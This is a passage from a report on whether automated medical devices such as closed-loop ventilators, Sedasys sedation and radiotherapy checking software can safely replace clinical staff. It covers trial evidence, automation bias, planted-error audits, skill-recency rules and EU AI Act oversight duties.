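| Oxygen on hospital wards | 300 | 85% | 63% |

Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) also found that closed-loop control kept patients closer to the target in a trial of 180 surgical patients, reported in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*. In the three-drug trial, 90% of patients in the automated group had an adverse event, compared with all patients under manual control. Investigators in the oxygen trial found no increase in serious adverse events, and staff made fewer manual adjustments. The investigators have not yet measured the effect on workload.

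Machines have an advantage at this task because they can correct a small drift within seconds, while a nurse visits only from time to time. But time on target overstates their performance, because the researchers scored each machine on the same signal it used to adjust treatment. If the signal is wrong, both the treatment and the score are wrong. Fingertip oxygen sensors, for example, can read too high in patients with dark skin, so a closed-loop device could give such a patient too little oxygen while recording nearly perfect control.

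Ventilators, which breathe for patients who cannot, can also work this way. *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation* describes systems in which clinicians choose acceptable ranges for oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the machine adjusts the size and rate of breaths, the pressure and the oxygen concentration. NEJM Clinician cites a pooled analysis in which such systems shortened patients' time on a ventilator, but most of the studies were small or took place in units with varying practices.

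Comparing automation with inconsistent manual care can make it look better than it is, because part of the benefit may come from following any fixed procedure. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) describes a fairer design, which compares the machine with staff who follow a protocol and measures how long patients are off the ventilator rather than how long they stay within target ranges.

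Anaesthetists or trained intensive-care staff were usually present in trials of this kind and could override the machine. In the ventilator study, the doctors and nurses had extensive training in the automated mode. These trials therefore tested a machine and a specialist working together. They provide little evidence of how often the specialist prevented harm, or what a less experienced person would have done.

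### Sedasys: sedation without an anaesthetist

Ethicon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, tried to remove the need for an anaesthesia specialist with Sedasys, a machine that gave propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopies and similar examinations of the stomach. Propofol works and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, so its US label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. With Sedasys, the doctor performing the examination and a nurse could give it themselves.

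FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes the machine's safeguards. The team entered a dose rate, and the machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient to squeeze a handset at intervals and limited dose increases according to the response. If oxygen began to fall, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If oxygen became very low or breathing stopped, the machine cut off the drug until a clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because it can have other causes and the doctor had to judge which applied.

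Ethicon tested its sedation machine, Sedasys, in 1,000 patients at eight centres. In the comparison group, nurses gave older sedatives under the doctor's direction. During colonoscopies, oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of Sedasys patients and 15% of the comparison group. No Sedasys patient died or had a serious adverse event. But deeper sedation than intended was more common with Sedasys, and about a third of patients in each group stopped breathing for at least 30 seconds.

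The trial did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist. It also changed the drug and the machine together, so its results cannot show how much of the benefit came from automation. Sedasys might have been safer than a nurse giving older drugs but less safe than an anaesthetist giving propofol.

In 2009, the FDA's outside advisers supported approving J&J's Sedasys sedation system, provided that a three-person team was present, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The FDA at first refused, and J&J appealed. In May 2013, the FDA approved the system for use only where an anaesthesia professional was on site and immediately available.

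FDA also specified what evidence might lead it to remove this restriction. One study would follow 866 patients and record how the team responded to alarms. A single confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place. Another would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthetist had to rescue one. It would fail if there were two rescues, or one caused by poor training. If one patient in 1,000 needed rescue, a study of this size would average seven or eight cases, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 0.5%. The original trial, with about 500 Sedasys patients, was far too small to rule out such a risk.

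Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, less than a year into a limited launch, but denied that safety was a factor. The device had a serious recall in 2015, but according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, this was because unapproved disinfecting methods degraded the control unit's plastic.

The way US hospitals are paid is a better explanation. Gapinski (2016) reported that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per patient and an anaesthetist $600 to $2,000. But insurers typically paid the hospital one fee for the procedure and its supplies, and paid the anaesthetist separately. A hospital that used Sedasys for 1,000 patients would save insurers at least $600,000, but would have to pay $150,000 to $200,000 for supplies out of its own fees. It might also pay up to $200,000 for the machine. If it still had to keep an anaesthetist on site, it could not save much on staff.

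The machine was also of limited use. The FDA had approved it only for relatively healthy patients. In *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, Mahmoud and Mason (2018) add that it could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, and that it was too slow for units that treat many patients a day. It could not provide the deep sedation that some doctors and patients wanted. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had also campaigned against it but later relented, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016).

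Hospitals had different experiences with Sedasys. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient, but later limited it to those who were hard to sedate because of the extra cost and set-up time. Virginia Mason in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported better efficiency and patient satisfaction. The failure of Sedasys is therefore better evidence about who pays for an anaesthetist than about whether patients need one.

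### When a small team is enough

Low staffing has worked best where failures develop slowly, the machine can measure the patient's condition, there is a safe fallback, and someone nearby knows how to use it. The table applies these conditions to one failure in each setting.

| Failure | Time to serious harm | What the machine measures | Fallback | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor reads too low | Hours | Glucose, but wrongly | Finger-prick test and injected insulin | The wearer or a carer |
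| Venous needle falls out | Minutes | Pressure, which may hardly change | Stop the pump | Clinic staff, or the patient at home |
| Sedated patient stops breathing | Minutes | Breathing, oxygen and response | Stop the drug and support breathing | A doctor and nurse, with an anaesthetist on site |
| Ventilator settings become unsuitable | Minutes to hours | Oxygen and carbon dioxide | Manual ventilation | Intensive-care staff |

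A device that can fail quickly may need less supervision if it can be stopped safely. Dialysis can fail within minutes, but stopping the pump is safe and simple, so a reliable blood sensor that stops it automatically could replace much of the watching by staff. Propofol wears off within minutes after the machine stops giving it, but the patient may need help breathing until then, which Sedasys could not provide. Better sensors would therefore reduce the need for staff more in dialysis than in sedation.

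Patients can also be better than staff at noticing a fault. A person with diabetes knows how high blood sugar feels, and Gedney felt the blood before anyone could have seen it. But this only works if the patient is awake and well enough to act, and if the fault causes symptoms in time.

Radiotherapy meets only some of these conditions. Staff can stop the beam safely in most cases, but a patient usually cannot feel an overdose, the injury may take weeks to appear, and nobody can undo the dose. Patients and relatives could not take over the therapist's check the way a person with diabetes can check a sensor.

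## Which measures keep errors from getting through?

When patients cannot notice a fault themselves, the hospital has to find it. It can add technical checks, help the remaining staff stay attentive and skilled, or remove staff checks slowly enough to see which errors each one catches. Of these measures, clinics have tested technical checks the most, while much of the evidence about keeping people attentive comes from laboratories and airports.

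### Hardware interlocks

A hardware interlock, such as the protective circuits in the Therac-20, physically blocks a dangerous action. It can act in a fraction of a second, faster than any operator, and works as well on the ten-thousandth treatment as on the first. A Therac-20 in Chicago blew fuses instead of burning patients, which is still among the best evidence for interlocks. Modern radiotherapy machines also have two radiation detectors in the beam, either of which can end the treatment.

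Interlocks protect only against the dangers that engineers foresaw, and they can't detect a bad treatment plan. Some also depend on a number that a person sets. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, found 12 cases with the wrong limit on treatment time. In 11 of them the limit was too short to deliver the full dose. In the other it was so long that it would have given little protection. Limits that are too short are also a safety problem, because frequent harmless stops get operators used to restarting without thinking, as happened with the Therac-25.

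### Automated plan and chart checks

An automated check is a program that reads the treatment plan and the patient's electronic record, compares them with each other and with the department's rules, and lists any mismatches, usually within seconds. ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society's congress, includes a report on such a script at Maastro, a large Dutch department. Over 28 weeks, the script found errors in about 400 of 1,228 plans (33%), and staff corrected them before approving the plans. Therapists estimated that the script saved 27% of their checking time.

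Nobody counted the errors the script missed, so the 33% is not a detection rate. The report also does not say how serious the errors were or how many a person would have caught anyway.

Such percentages can depend heavily on what a program looks for. Semeniuk and Wroe's tool found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans that were about to go to a physicist. Most of the errors were minor, but five plans had errors so serious that staff had to replan the treatment. The monthly rate rose from about 25% to about 55% when the team added a check that the scheduled images matched the prescribed ones, although the planners' work had not got worse.

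The team also ran the tool on 159 plans that physicists had already approved, and it found errors in 37.1% of them. These were different plans, so the gap between 48.6% and 37.1% doesn't measure what the physicists caught. The physicists were good at stopping severe errors, such as a wrong dose or body site, but they let through more mistakes in outlines, imaging orders and the instructions for shifting the patient into position. Some of these mistakes matter, since 36% of the faulty shift instructions gave a wrong distance or direction.

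Software can review delivered treatments too. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an automatic treatment record review system for quality assurance*, ran a program alongside two senior physicists at a Beijing hospital for six months. The program took 4 seconds per record, compared with almost 5 minutes for the physicists. It flagged an average of 21 anomalies a day, including all 13 that the physicists found. The paper calls the difference in anomalies found statistically insignificant, but it seems to have tested the numbers for one average day instead of the full six months. It also gives two conflicting figures for the share of records with anomalies, 0.76% and 3.33%.

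A better test is whether fewer errors reach the treatment machine. Cleveland Clinic's *Automated Screening Reduces Errors in Radiation Treatment Planning* (2019) reports that serious errors and near misses in planning fell from 14 in 2014, when the hospital introduced its checking program, to 3 in 2015, and stayed at 5 or fewer through 2018. Chance would rarely produce a fall that large, but the hospital had no comparison group and relied on therapists to report what they found.

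These programs also take work to maintain. In 2017 the hospital replaced five of its six treatment machines, and total planning errors rose from 18 to 46, most of them minor. The total fell to 33 the next year as staff revised the program.

*Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic* (Clouser, Chen and Rong, 2021) is a published debate in which Quan Chen argues that a program cannot catch an error its designers did not foresee or a mistake in the chart it reads. If nobody ticks the box for previous radiotherapy, the program treats the patient as new, whereas a physicist may have heard about the earlier treatment in a meeting or an email. Edward Clouser replies that the hospital should get that information to the program, and that lessons stay in the code even when people forget them. But he agrees that software cannot yet replace the reviewers.

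Consistent with Chen's argument, Semeniuk and Wroe's tool leaves some checks to people, including whether the planners used the correct scan and whether the plan reflects the doctor's intent. No physicist caught the wrong scan in the 2018 test with planted errors. Software is therefore taking over many comparisons that people already do fairly well, but people still have to catch one of the errors they miss most.

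Staff may also use a checking script in ways its designers did not intend. At Maastro, only half of the therapists completed the compulsory online training, and therapists began running the script on kinds of treatment it was not approved for, up to ten times a week, without knowing that this was risky. The department discovered the problem only because it was monitoring use of the script, and solved it with targeted training.

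### Measuring the dose during treatment

A flat detector behind the patient can measure the radiation that passes through the body, and software compares the result with the dose expected from the plan. Bojechko, Phillps and colleagues (2015), in *A quantification of the effectiveness of EPID dosimetry and software-based plan verification*, estimated how many errors this could reveal. They studied 343 potentially severe incidents from one institution's records, about two-thirds of them in ordinary external-beam treatment. Measuring the beam before treatment, without the patient, could have detected 6% of the external-beam incidents. Measuring it during the first session could have detected 74%, and combining all the measurements with automated plan checks, 91%.

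The difference is so large because most of the incidents involved the patient's position, which a test without a patient cannot check. Losing the machine test in online adaptive radiotherapy is therefore less worrying than it first seems, although running it in time would have prevented all three overdoses in New York. The percentages are also upper limits, because they describe what a measurement could show, and someone still has to notice the result and act on it.

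Measurement during a session cannot prevent an error in that session unless the software can stop the beam. Weight loss or gas in the bowel can also change the reading, so a department that sets a tight limit will investigate many harmless differences.

### Why shared data weakens a check

A check is independent of a device only if a fault in the device, or in the information it uses, leaves the check unaffected. Two programs from different companies can both be wrong if they read the same faulty outline, which is called a common-cause failure. A hospital can look for such weaknesses by listing the information each check uses and identifying what the treatment device also relies on.

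| Check | What it reads | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | The position or state of a machine part | A beam with the wrong equipment in place | A wrong plan, correctly delivered |
| Second dose calculation | The plan, scan and outlines | A calculation error | The wrong patient's scan |
| Automated chart check | The plan and the patient record | A mismatch between them | A mistake copied into both |
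| Dose measurement during treatment | Radiation leaving the patient | A badly positioned patient | A tumour outlined in the wrong place |

Sharing software causes a similar problem. If a device and its check use the same code to read a scan, a bug in that code can affect both in the same way. A check can also miss recent changes to a plan. Semeniuk and Wroe's tool reads a copy of the patient database that normally updates every 30 minutes, and in some clinics staff can still edit a plan after the check. The tool records when it ran so that a physicist can see whether it checked the current version.

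### Planted errors

Airports have long used fake threats to keep screeners looking for something they almost never see. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of a small share of real bags, and immediately tells the screener whether a suspicious item was one of the added images. Each screener also gets a score based on the results.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But screeners detected 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so scores on planted images exaggerate how well people detect real threats. One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic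 Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Laboratory experiments have tested whether planted targets improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a rare letter among similar shapes. The students found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained it. When there were two possible letters, detection improved mainly for the one that appeared more often in the extra trials. A department that planted only wrong doses might therefore make its physicists better at finding wrong doses but not wrong margins.

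Planting targets can also make people raise more false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown that people miss rare tools in cluttered images, later tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared planting with double reading in a laboratory task modelled on mammography, using imitation tumours. Planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with tumours from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

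A radiotherapy department could plant errors in the records of imaginary patients, which physicists would review along with those of real patients. It would have to make sure that no treatment machine could load the imaginary patients' treatment plans. It should also tell physicists never to dismiss a suspicious finding just because it was not planted. Airport screeners may make that mistake by assuming that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image.

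The airport figures are harder to apply to physicists' plan reviews. Buser and colleagues found that each screener must see about 100 planted images to get a moderately reliable score. A physicist who reviews 1,100 plans a year, with errors planted in 2.9% of them as at that airport, would take about three years to reach 100. Planted errors are therefore a poor way to rank individual physicists, but ten physicists together would see more than 300 a year, enough to estimate the department's detection rate to within about five percentage points.

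### Making reviewers form their own view

Short returns to manual control may restore attention. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy used a flight simulator in which a computer monitored the engine. Some volunteers took over the monitoring for ten minutes midway through the experiment. After the computer resumed, they caught more of its failures than volunteers who had never taken over.

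In radiotherapy, an oncologist could stay in practice by outlining every tenth case by hand. Where automatic outlining saves 28 minutes per case, as in the head and neck study, this would reduce the average saving by just under 3 minutes per case. With closed-loop devices, practising on patients might make their care worse. Patients in the three-drug anaesthesia trial spent less time on target under manual control, so a simulator is a better place to practise.

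It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. If AI did cause the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, working regularly without it was not enough to protect the doctors.

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar methods with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong AI advice less often with these methods than when they were shown the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this mistake most.

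*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists worked differently when they recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's. Those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording findings first took no extra time. It therefore protects against bad advice from the AI partly by making reviewers less likely to accept any of its advice, and it helps most where the AI is no better than the reviewer.

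Radiotherapy would take much longer if the oncologist had to draw every outline before seeing the software's version. It would be quicker to ask beforehand for only a few facts, such as the expected dose, the margin and which lymph nodes belong in the target. This would address the weakness in the study by Court and colleagues, in which some physicists never commented on the margins.

Training can also include cases in which the machine fails. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey taught 24 people to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin, with software that diagnosed faults. People whose training included wrong diagnoses later checked more of the evidence before accepting the software's advice. Just telling people that the software could be wrong worked less well. The study was small and could not show how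 long the habit would last in a job where the software is almost always right, so a hospital would probably have to repeat such training.

### Keeping skills in use

Simulation lets staff practise rare emergencies without endangering anyone. William McGaghie and colleagues (2011) combined 14 studies in *Does Simulation-Based Medical Education With Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results Than Traditional Clinical Education?* and found that simulation with repeated, focused practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. Gan and Gan cite this result but caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work. A simulator that can teach a dialysis nurse to respond to a dislodged needle is less likely to teach the nurse to recognise a patient who merely looks unwell.

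Other industries require recent practice by law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires the operator of a US power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter (56 or 60 hours, about 11% of full-time work). An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming.

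The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days, in the type of aircraft they fly or an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three take-offs and landings under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

Both rules measure how often someone does the job, not how well they can do it without automation. The pilot rule does not specify how much of a landing the pilot must fly by hand. Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so. Reactor operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies every year, which comes closer to measuring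 what they can do when something fails.

The closest clinical equivalent to the reactor rule would apply to experts who no longer attend every session. An oncologist who attends only first sessions, as at the Royal Marsden, may not have watched a later one for months, and is then in a similar position to a licensed operator who has moved to an office job. The table shows how a hospital might adapt the two rules. Its quantities are illustrative and have not been tested as thresholds.

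| Person | Skill needed when automation fails | Possible rule for each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist on call for adaptive sessions | Judging an unusual outline quickly | Attend ten sessions and outline three targets by hand |
| Physicist who reviews automated plans | Finding an error without the checking program | Review ten plans unaided, some with planted errors |
| Dialysis nurse or home patient | Stopping the pump and controlling bleeding | Rehearse one dislodged needle |
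| Wearer of an insulin system | Measuring glucose and dosing by hand | Manage one day's meals without the automation, with medical advice |

How often staff need practice depends on how fast they lose the skill. Suppose a physicist starts 20% above the required level and loses 5% of the skill each month. After *n* months the physicist has 1.2 × 0.95ⁿ times the required skill, which falls below 1 after about three and a half months. Quarterly practice would then be just enough, but twice a year would be too seldom. A hospital would have to measure how fast its own staff lose the skill, ideally by testing them without the software instead of counting the hours they worked with it.

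### Removing one check at a time

A hospital that removes several checks at once cannot tell which of them was preventing errors. It learns more by first recording what each check catches and then removing them one at a time. The useful measure of a check is the number of errors that only it catches.

Maastro had assumed that it would keep its manual checks alongside the script. But staff used the script for only 37% of plans at first, and usage passed 90% only after the department made it part of the standard workflow and removed the duplicate manual checks. The report does not give the number of errors that the manual checks had caught on their own, so readers cannot tell whether removing them let more errors through.

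### A trial for one device

If local rules allow, a hospital that uses Ethos for prostate cancer could run a four-stage trial to find out whether the oncologist still needs to review the outlines at every session.

1. For six months, everyone attends. The therapists correct the outlines and record their approval before the oncologist comments. Staff log every error that the oncologist then finds, with the harm it could have caused.
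2. The oncologist watches remotely and speaks only to prevent harm. This shows whether the therapists work differently when they don't expect a correction.
3. The hospital randomly assigns sessions to go ahead with or without the oncologist's review. Everything else stays the same, including the physicist's second calculation. A different oncologist audits the sessions before the patient's next treatment, without knowing which had been reviewed.
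4. If the results are acceptable, the hospital stops the reviews and repeats the audit after six and twelve months, in case attention or skill declines slowly.

The main measurement would be the number of sessions per 1,000 with an uncorrected outlining error large enough to push the dose outside a preset limit. The auditor should draw at least some outlines from scratch, because an auditor who started from the software's outline might leave its mistakes in place, as physicians did in the bladder cancer experiment.

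Serious errors are rare, which makes an increase hard to detect. Huang and colleagues report only one or two actual incidents a year at a hospital that delivers roughly 150,000 treatments annually, or about 1 per 100,000. The table shows how many sessions a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting an increase at the usual 5% significance level. The first two error rates are hypothetical. The last column assumes a machine that treats 12 patients a day, 250 days a year.

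| Error counted | Rate with the review | Increase to detect | Sessions in each group | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline error above the limit | 20 per 1,000 | To 30 per 1,000 | 3,800 | 2.5 |
| Potentially serious error | 1 per 1,000 | To 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 | 16 |
| Actual incident | 1 per 100,000 | To 2 per 100,000 | 2.35 million | 1,570 |

The real numbers would be even higher, because sessions with the same patient resemble one another and so provide less information than sessions with different patients. Even if a trial of 3,000 sessions had no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per 1,000.

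Five hospitals together could complete the trial of outlining errors in about six months, but they could not directly measure the incidents that matter most. They would have to assume that rare errors become more frequent when common ones do, which may be wrong if therapists handle ordinary anatomy well but miss unusual cases. Simulated sessions with planted errors can provide some of the missing evidence. With about 90 unusual cases in each group, these sessions could show a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 50%.

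The hospital also needs to set a stopping rule in advance, so that nobody has to decide during the trial whether a run of errors is bad luck. Suppose the acceptable rate of potentially serious errors is 1 per 1,000 and the trial includes 3,000 sessions without the oncologist. At that rate, the hospital would expect three such errors. The table compares two stopping rules.

| Rule | Chance of stopping if the rate is acceptable | Chance if it has doubled | Chance if it has tripled |
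|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the fifth error | 18% | 71% | 95% |
| Stop at the seventh error | 3% | 39% | 79% |

The stricter rule protects patients better but has nearly a one in five chance of ending a trial in which nothing is wrong. The hospital can accept that risk for this device because stopping early only means bringing the oncologist back. It should also pause the trial after any single error that causes serious harm. Both measures require the oncologist to be available, so the hospital should not give the oncologist's hours to another clinic until the twelve-month audit is complete.

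## Who decides how many staff must be present?

No general rule requires a hospital to run such a trial before removing a staff member from the treatment room. Several organisations influence staffing, but each decides only part of it.

| Who | What they decide | What they usually leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | What the device is for, who should use it and what training they need | How many patients one user can supervise |
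| Regulator or certification body | Whether the device is acceptable when used as the manufacturer intends | The rota |
| Professional body | Recommended numbers and roles | Whether hospitals follow the recommendation |
| Hospital | The rota, local training and who may approve what | The design of the device |

A regulator can set staffing requirements when it approves a device, as the FDA did when it required an anaesthesia professional on site for Sedasys. Such conditions are uncommon. US law otherwise prevents the agency from regulating the practice of medicine, so hospitals mostly decide for themselves who must be present when a device is used.

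### What manufacturers must show

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to control risks in a fixed order. They must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, uses the same order.

A blood sensor that stops the pump when a dialysis needle slips out is a protective measure. An instruction to check the needle every 30 minutes is only a warning, and it works only if someone is there to follow it. Manufacturers should therefore rely on watchful staff only for risks they could not eliminate through engineering. But this order of priority does not guarantee that patients get the better protection, as the US experience with blood sensors showed.

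Manufacturers must also show that the intended users can operate the device safely. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, who carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of showing it at least once. If one in 100 makes it, the chance is only 14%, although near misses and interviews may still reveal the problem.

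These tests are good for finding confusing screens. They last hours, so they can't show whether a therapist will still be checking carefully after a year without a fault. They also usually involve one user and one device, but a hospital may later ask one person to watch four devices.

Two further documents cover closed-loop devices, but neither sets a number of staff or how far away they may be. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the FDA asks manufacturers to consider complacency and loss of situational awareness among users, and to plan how the device will hand back control. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers controller design and calls for a fallback mode for when automatic control is no longer safe. For example, an anaesthesia system that loses its brain signal might hold the last drug rate and sound an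 alarm, and someone must then be close enough to take over.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with human supervision more directly. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the systems and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

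Neither article sets a number of staff for medical devices. But Article 14 requires two people to verify each match made by certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, so the legislators were willing to set a number where they saw a particular danger. Article 26 leaves user organisations free to organise their own resources. It does not cover a person who wears an insulin system at home, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

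The Act is similarly vague about keeping people competent. Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how overseers keep their skills when AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they can still do the work when the AI is unavailable. A hospital could train its therapists well in the first month and arguably comply for years without training them again. US reactor operators and airline pilots, by contrast, must show recent practice.

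These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, which includes Articles 14 and 26.

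The amendment also changed how the Act treats devices:

- AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component just because it is inside a regulated product. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's analysis of the political agreement, this exclusion does not apply if a malfunction would endanger health. Software that outlines tumours would therefore probably remain high-risk, while software that schedules appointments on the same machine might not.
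- The European Commission can switch off individual AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. Until it does, manufacturers must satisfy both sets of rules.
- Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support it, which is a weaker duty.

MedTech Europe (2026), the device manufacturers' trade association, had argued for applying the AI requirements through device law alone. Machinery makers obtained such an arrangement (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), but device manufacturers did not. This could still change, because a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and limit the AI Act's role. If it passes, Article 14's requirements may reach hospitals in a different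 form, or only in part.

### When a hospital cuts staff later

Suppose a hospital installs an approved radiotherapy machine and has an oncologist attend every session, but a year later starts running sessions without one. The machine has not changed, so the manufacturer does not need a new approval. EU law requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence about devices in use, but a manufacturer may learn about the staffing change only after something goes wrong.

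The instructions for use are the strongest constraint. If they require a physician to approve each plan, a hospital that drops this step is using the device outside its instructions, and from August 2028 that would also conflict with Article 26. The hospital has much more freedom if the instructions require only a "qualified" user. In the UK, for instance, radiation law lets the employer entitle a trained therapist to take on tasks that a doctor used to do. A manufacturer selling a labour-saving machine has a commercial reason to choose the vaguer wording.

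The EU's radiation protection directive (2013/59/Euratom) also requires each radiotherapy department's quality assurance programme to include a study of the risk of accidental or unintended exposures, and the UK has the same requirement. A careful department would repeat that study before changing which staff attend, but the directive does not list a rota change as a reason to do so. Scotland comes closer to a general duty with its Health and Care (Staffing) Act 2019, in force since April 2024, which requires health boards to assess staffing in real time and have a procedure for escalating the risks that staff report. These measures could reveal a dangerously understaffed shift, but not an error that nobody present could recognise.

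### Staffing rules for radiotherapy and dialysis

The law in both the US and the UK mostly requires enough competent staff and leaves the number to others.

| Treatment | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | A physician and a physicist present throughout gamma radiosurgery, but no federal number for linear accelerators | Trained and entitled operators, with a medical physics expert closely involved |
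| Dialysis in a clinic | Adequate staff for patients' needs, with a registered nurse on site throughout | In England, sufficient numbers of competent staff, with no legal ratio |

Gamma radiosurgery aims many beams from radioactive cobalt at a small target, usually in the brain. The US nuclear regulator sets the staffing rule because the machine contains radioactive material. A linear accelerator makes its beam electrically, so the states regulate it, even when it treats the same kind of tumour. The legal minimum number of staff can therefore depend on how a machine produces radiation, regardless of how automated it is.

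Professional and international bodies supply most of the staffing numbers. In *Setting Up a Radiotherapy Programme* (2008), the IAEA recommended two therapists for a machine that treats up to 25 patients a day and four for one that treats up to 50. In 2005, the UK's Society and College of Radiographers published a benchmark of 1.33 full-time posts for each hour a machine runs per day. The benchmark includes staff for a department's core radiotherapy work as well as those at the console. A machine that runs eight hours a day would need between ten and eleven posts.

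In the Royal Marsden simulation, therapist-led outlining let the machine run 40 hours a week instead of 16. Over a five-day week, that is an extra 4.8 hours a day, which would require about six more posts under the benchmark. Adaptive treatment may need a different figure, but a hospital short of therapists as well as doctors may not be able to use all the machine time it gains.

These ratios draw mainly on expert judgement and on departments' workloads when the recommendations appeared, not on comparisons of error rates at different staffing levels. In *Staffing in Radiotherapy* (2015), the IAEA moved to a calculation that adds up the time each activity takes. This adapts better to new technology, but it omits incidental checks because they take no time of their own. If software halves the time for a task, the calculation gives a lower staffing requirement without accounting for any incidental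 checks lost.

The evidence on dialysis is slightly more direct. Charlotte Thomas-Hawkins, Linda Flynn and Sean Clarke (2008) surveyed nurses in US dialysis units. Nurses who had more patients, and those who left more tasks undone, were more likely to report frequent drops in blood pressure and shortened treatments. But the same nurses described both the staffing and the outcomes, so overworked nurses may have described both more negatively. A few US states, including Georgia and South Carolina, have gone beyond the federal rule by setting staff-to-patient ratios.

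In 2020, California voters rejected a ballot measure that would have required a doctor on site during dialysis, and in 2022 they rejected a version that would also have accepted a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. A health workers' union backed both measures and the large dialysis companies opposed them, so each side had its own interest in the number of staff.

### One pilot at the controls

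Airliners normally fly with two pilots. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot sleep for two hours or more during the cruise while the other flies alone, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two experiments in realistic flight simulators.

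Researchers found that the second pilot does several things that nobody has to schedule. A colleague in the next seat notices sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical input, and can ask what is wrong. In one simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other pilot was incapacitated. The sensors the researchers examined were not accurate enough to match this. The second pilot also cross-checks decisions. In one test flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

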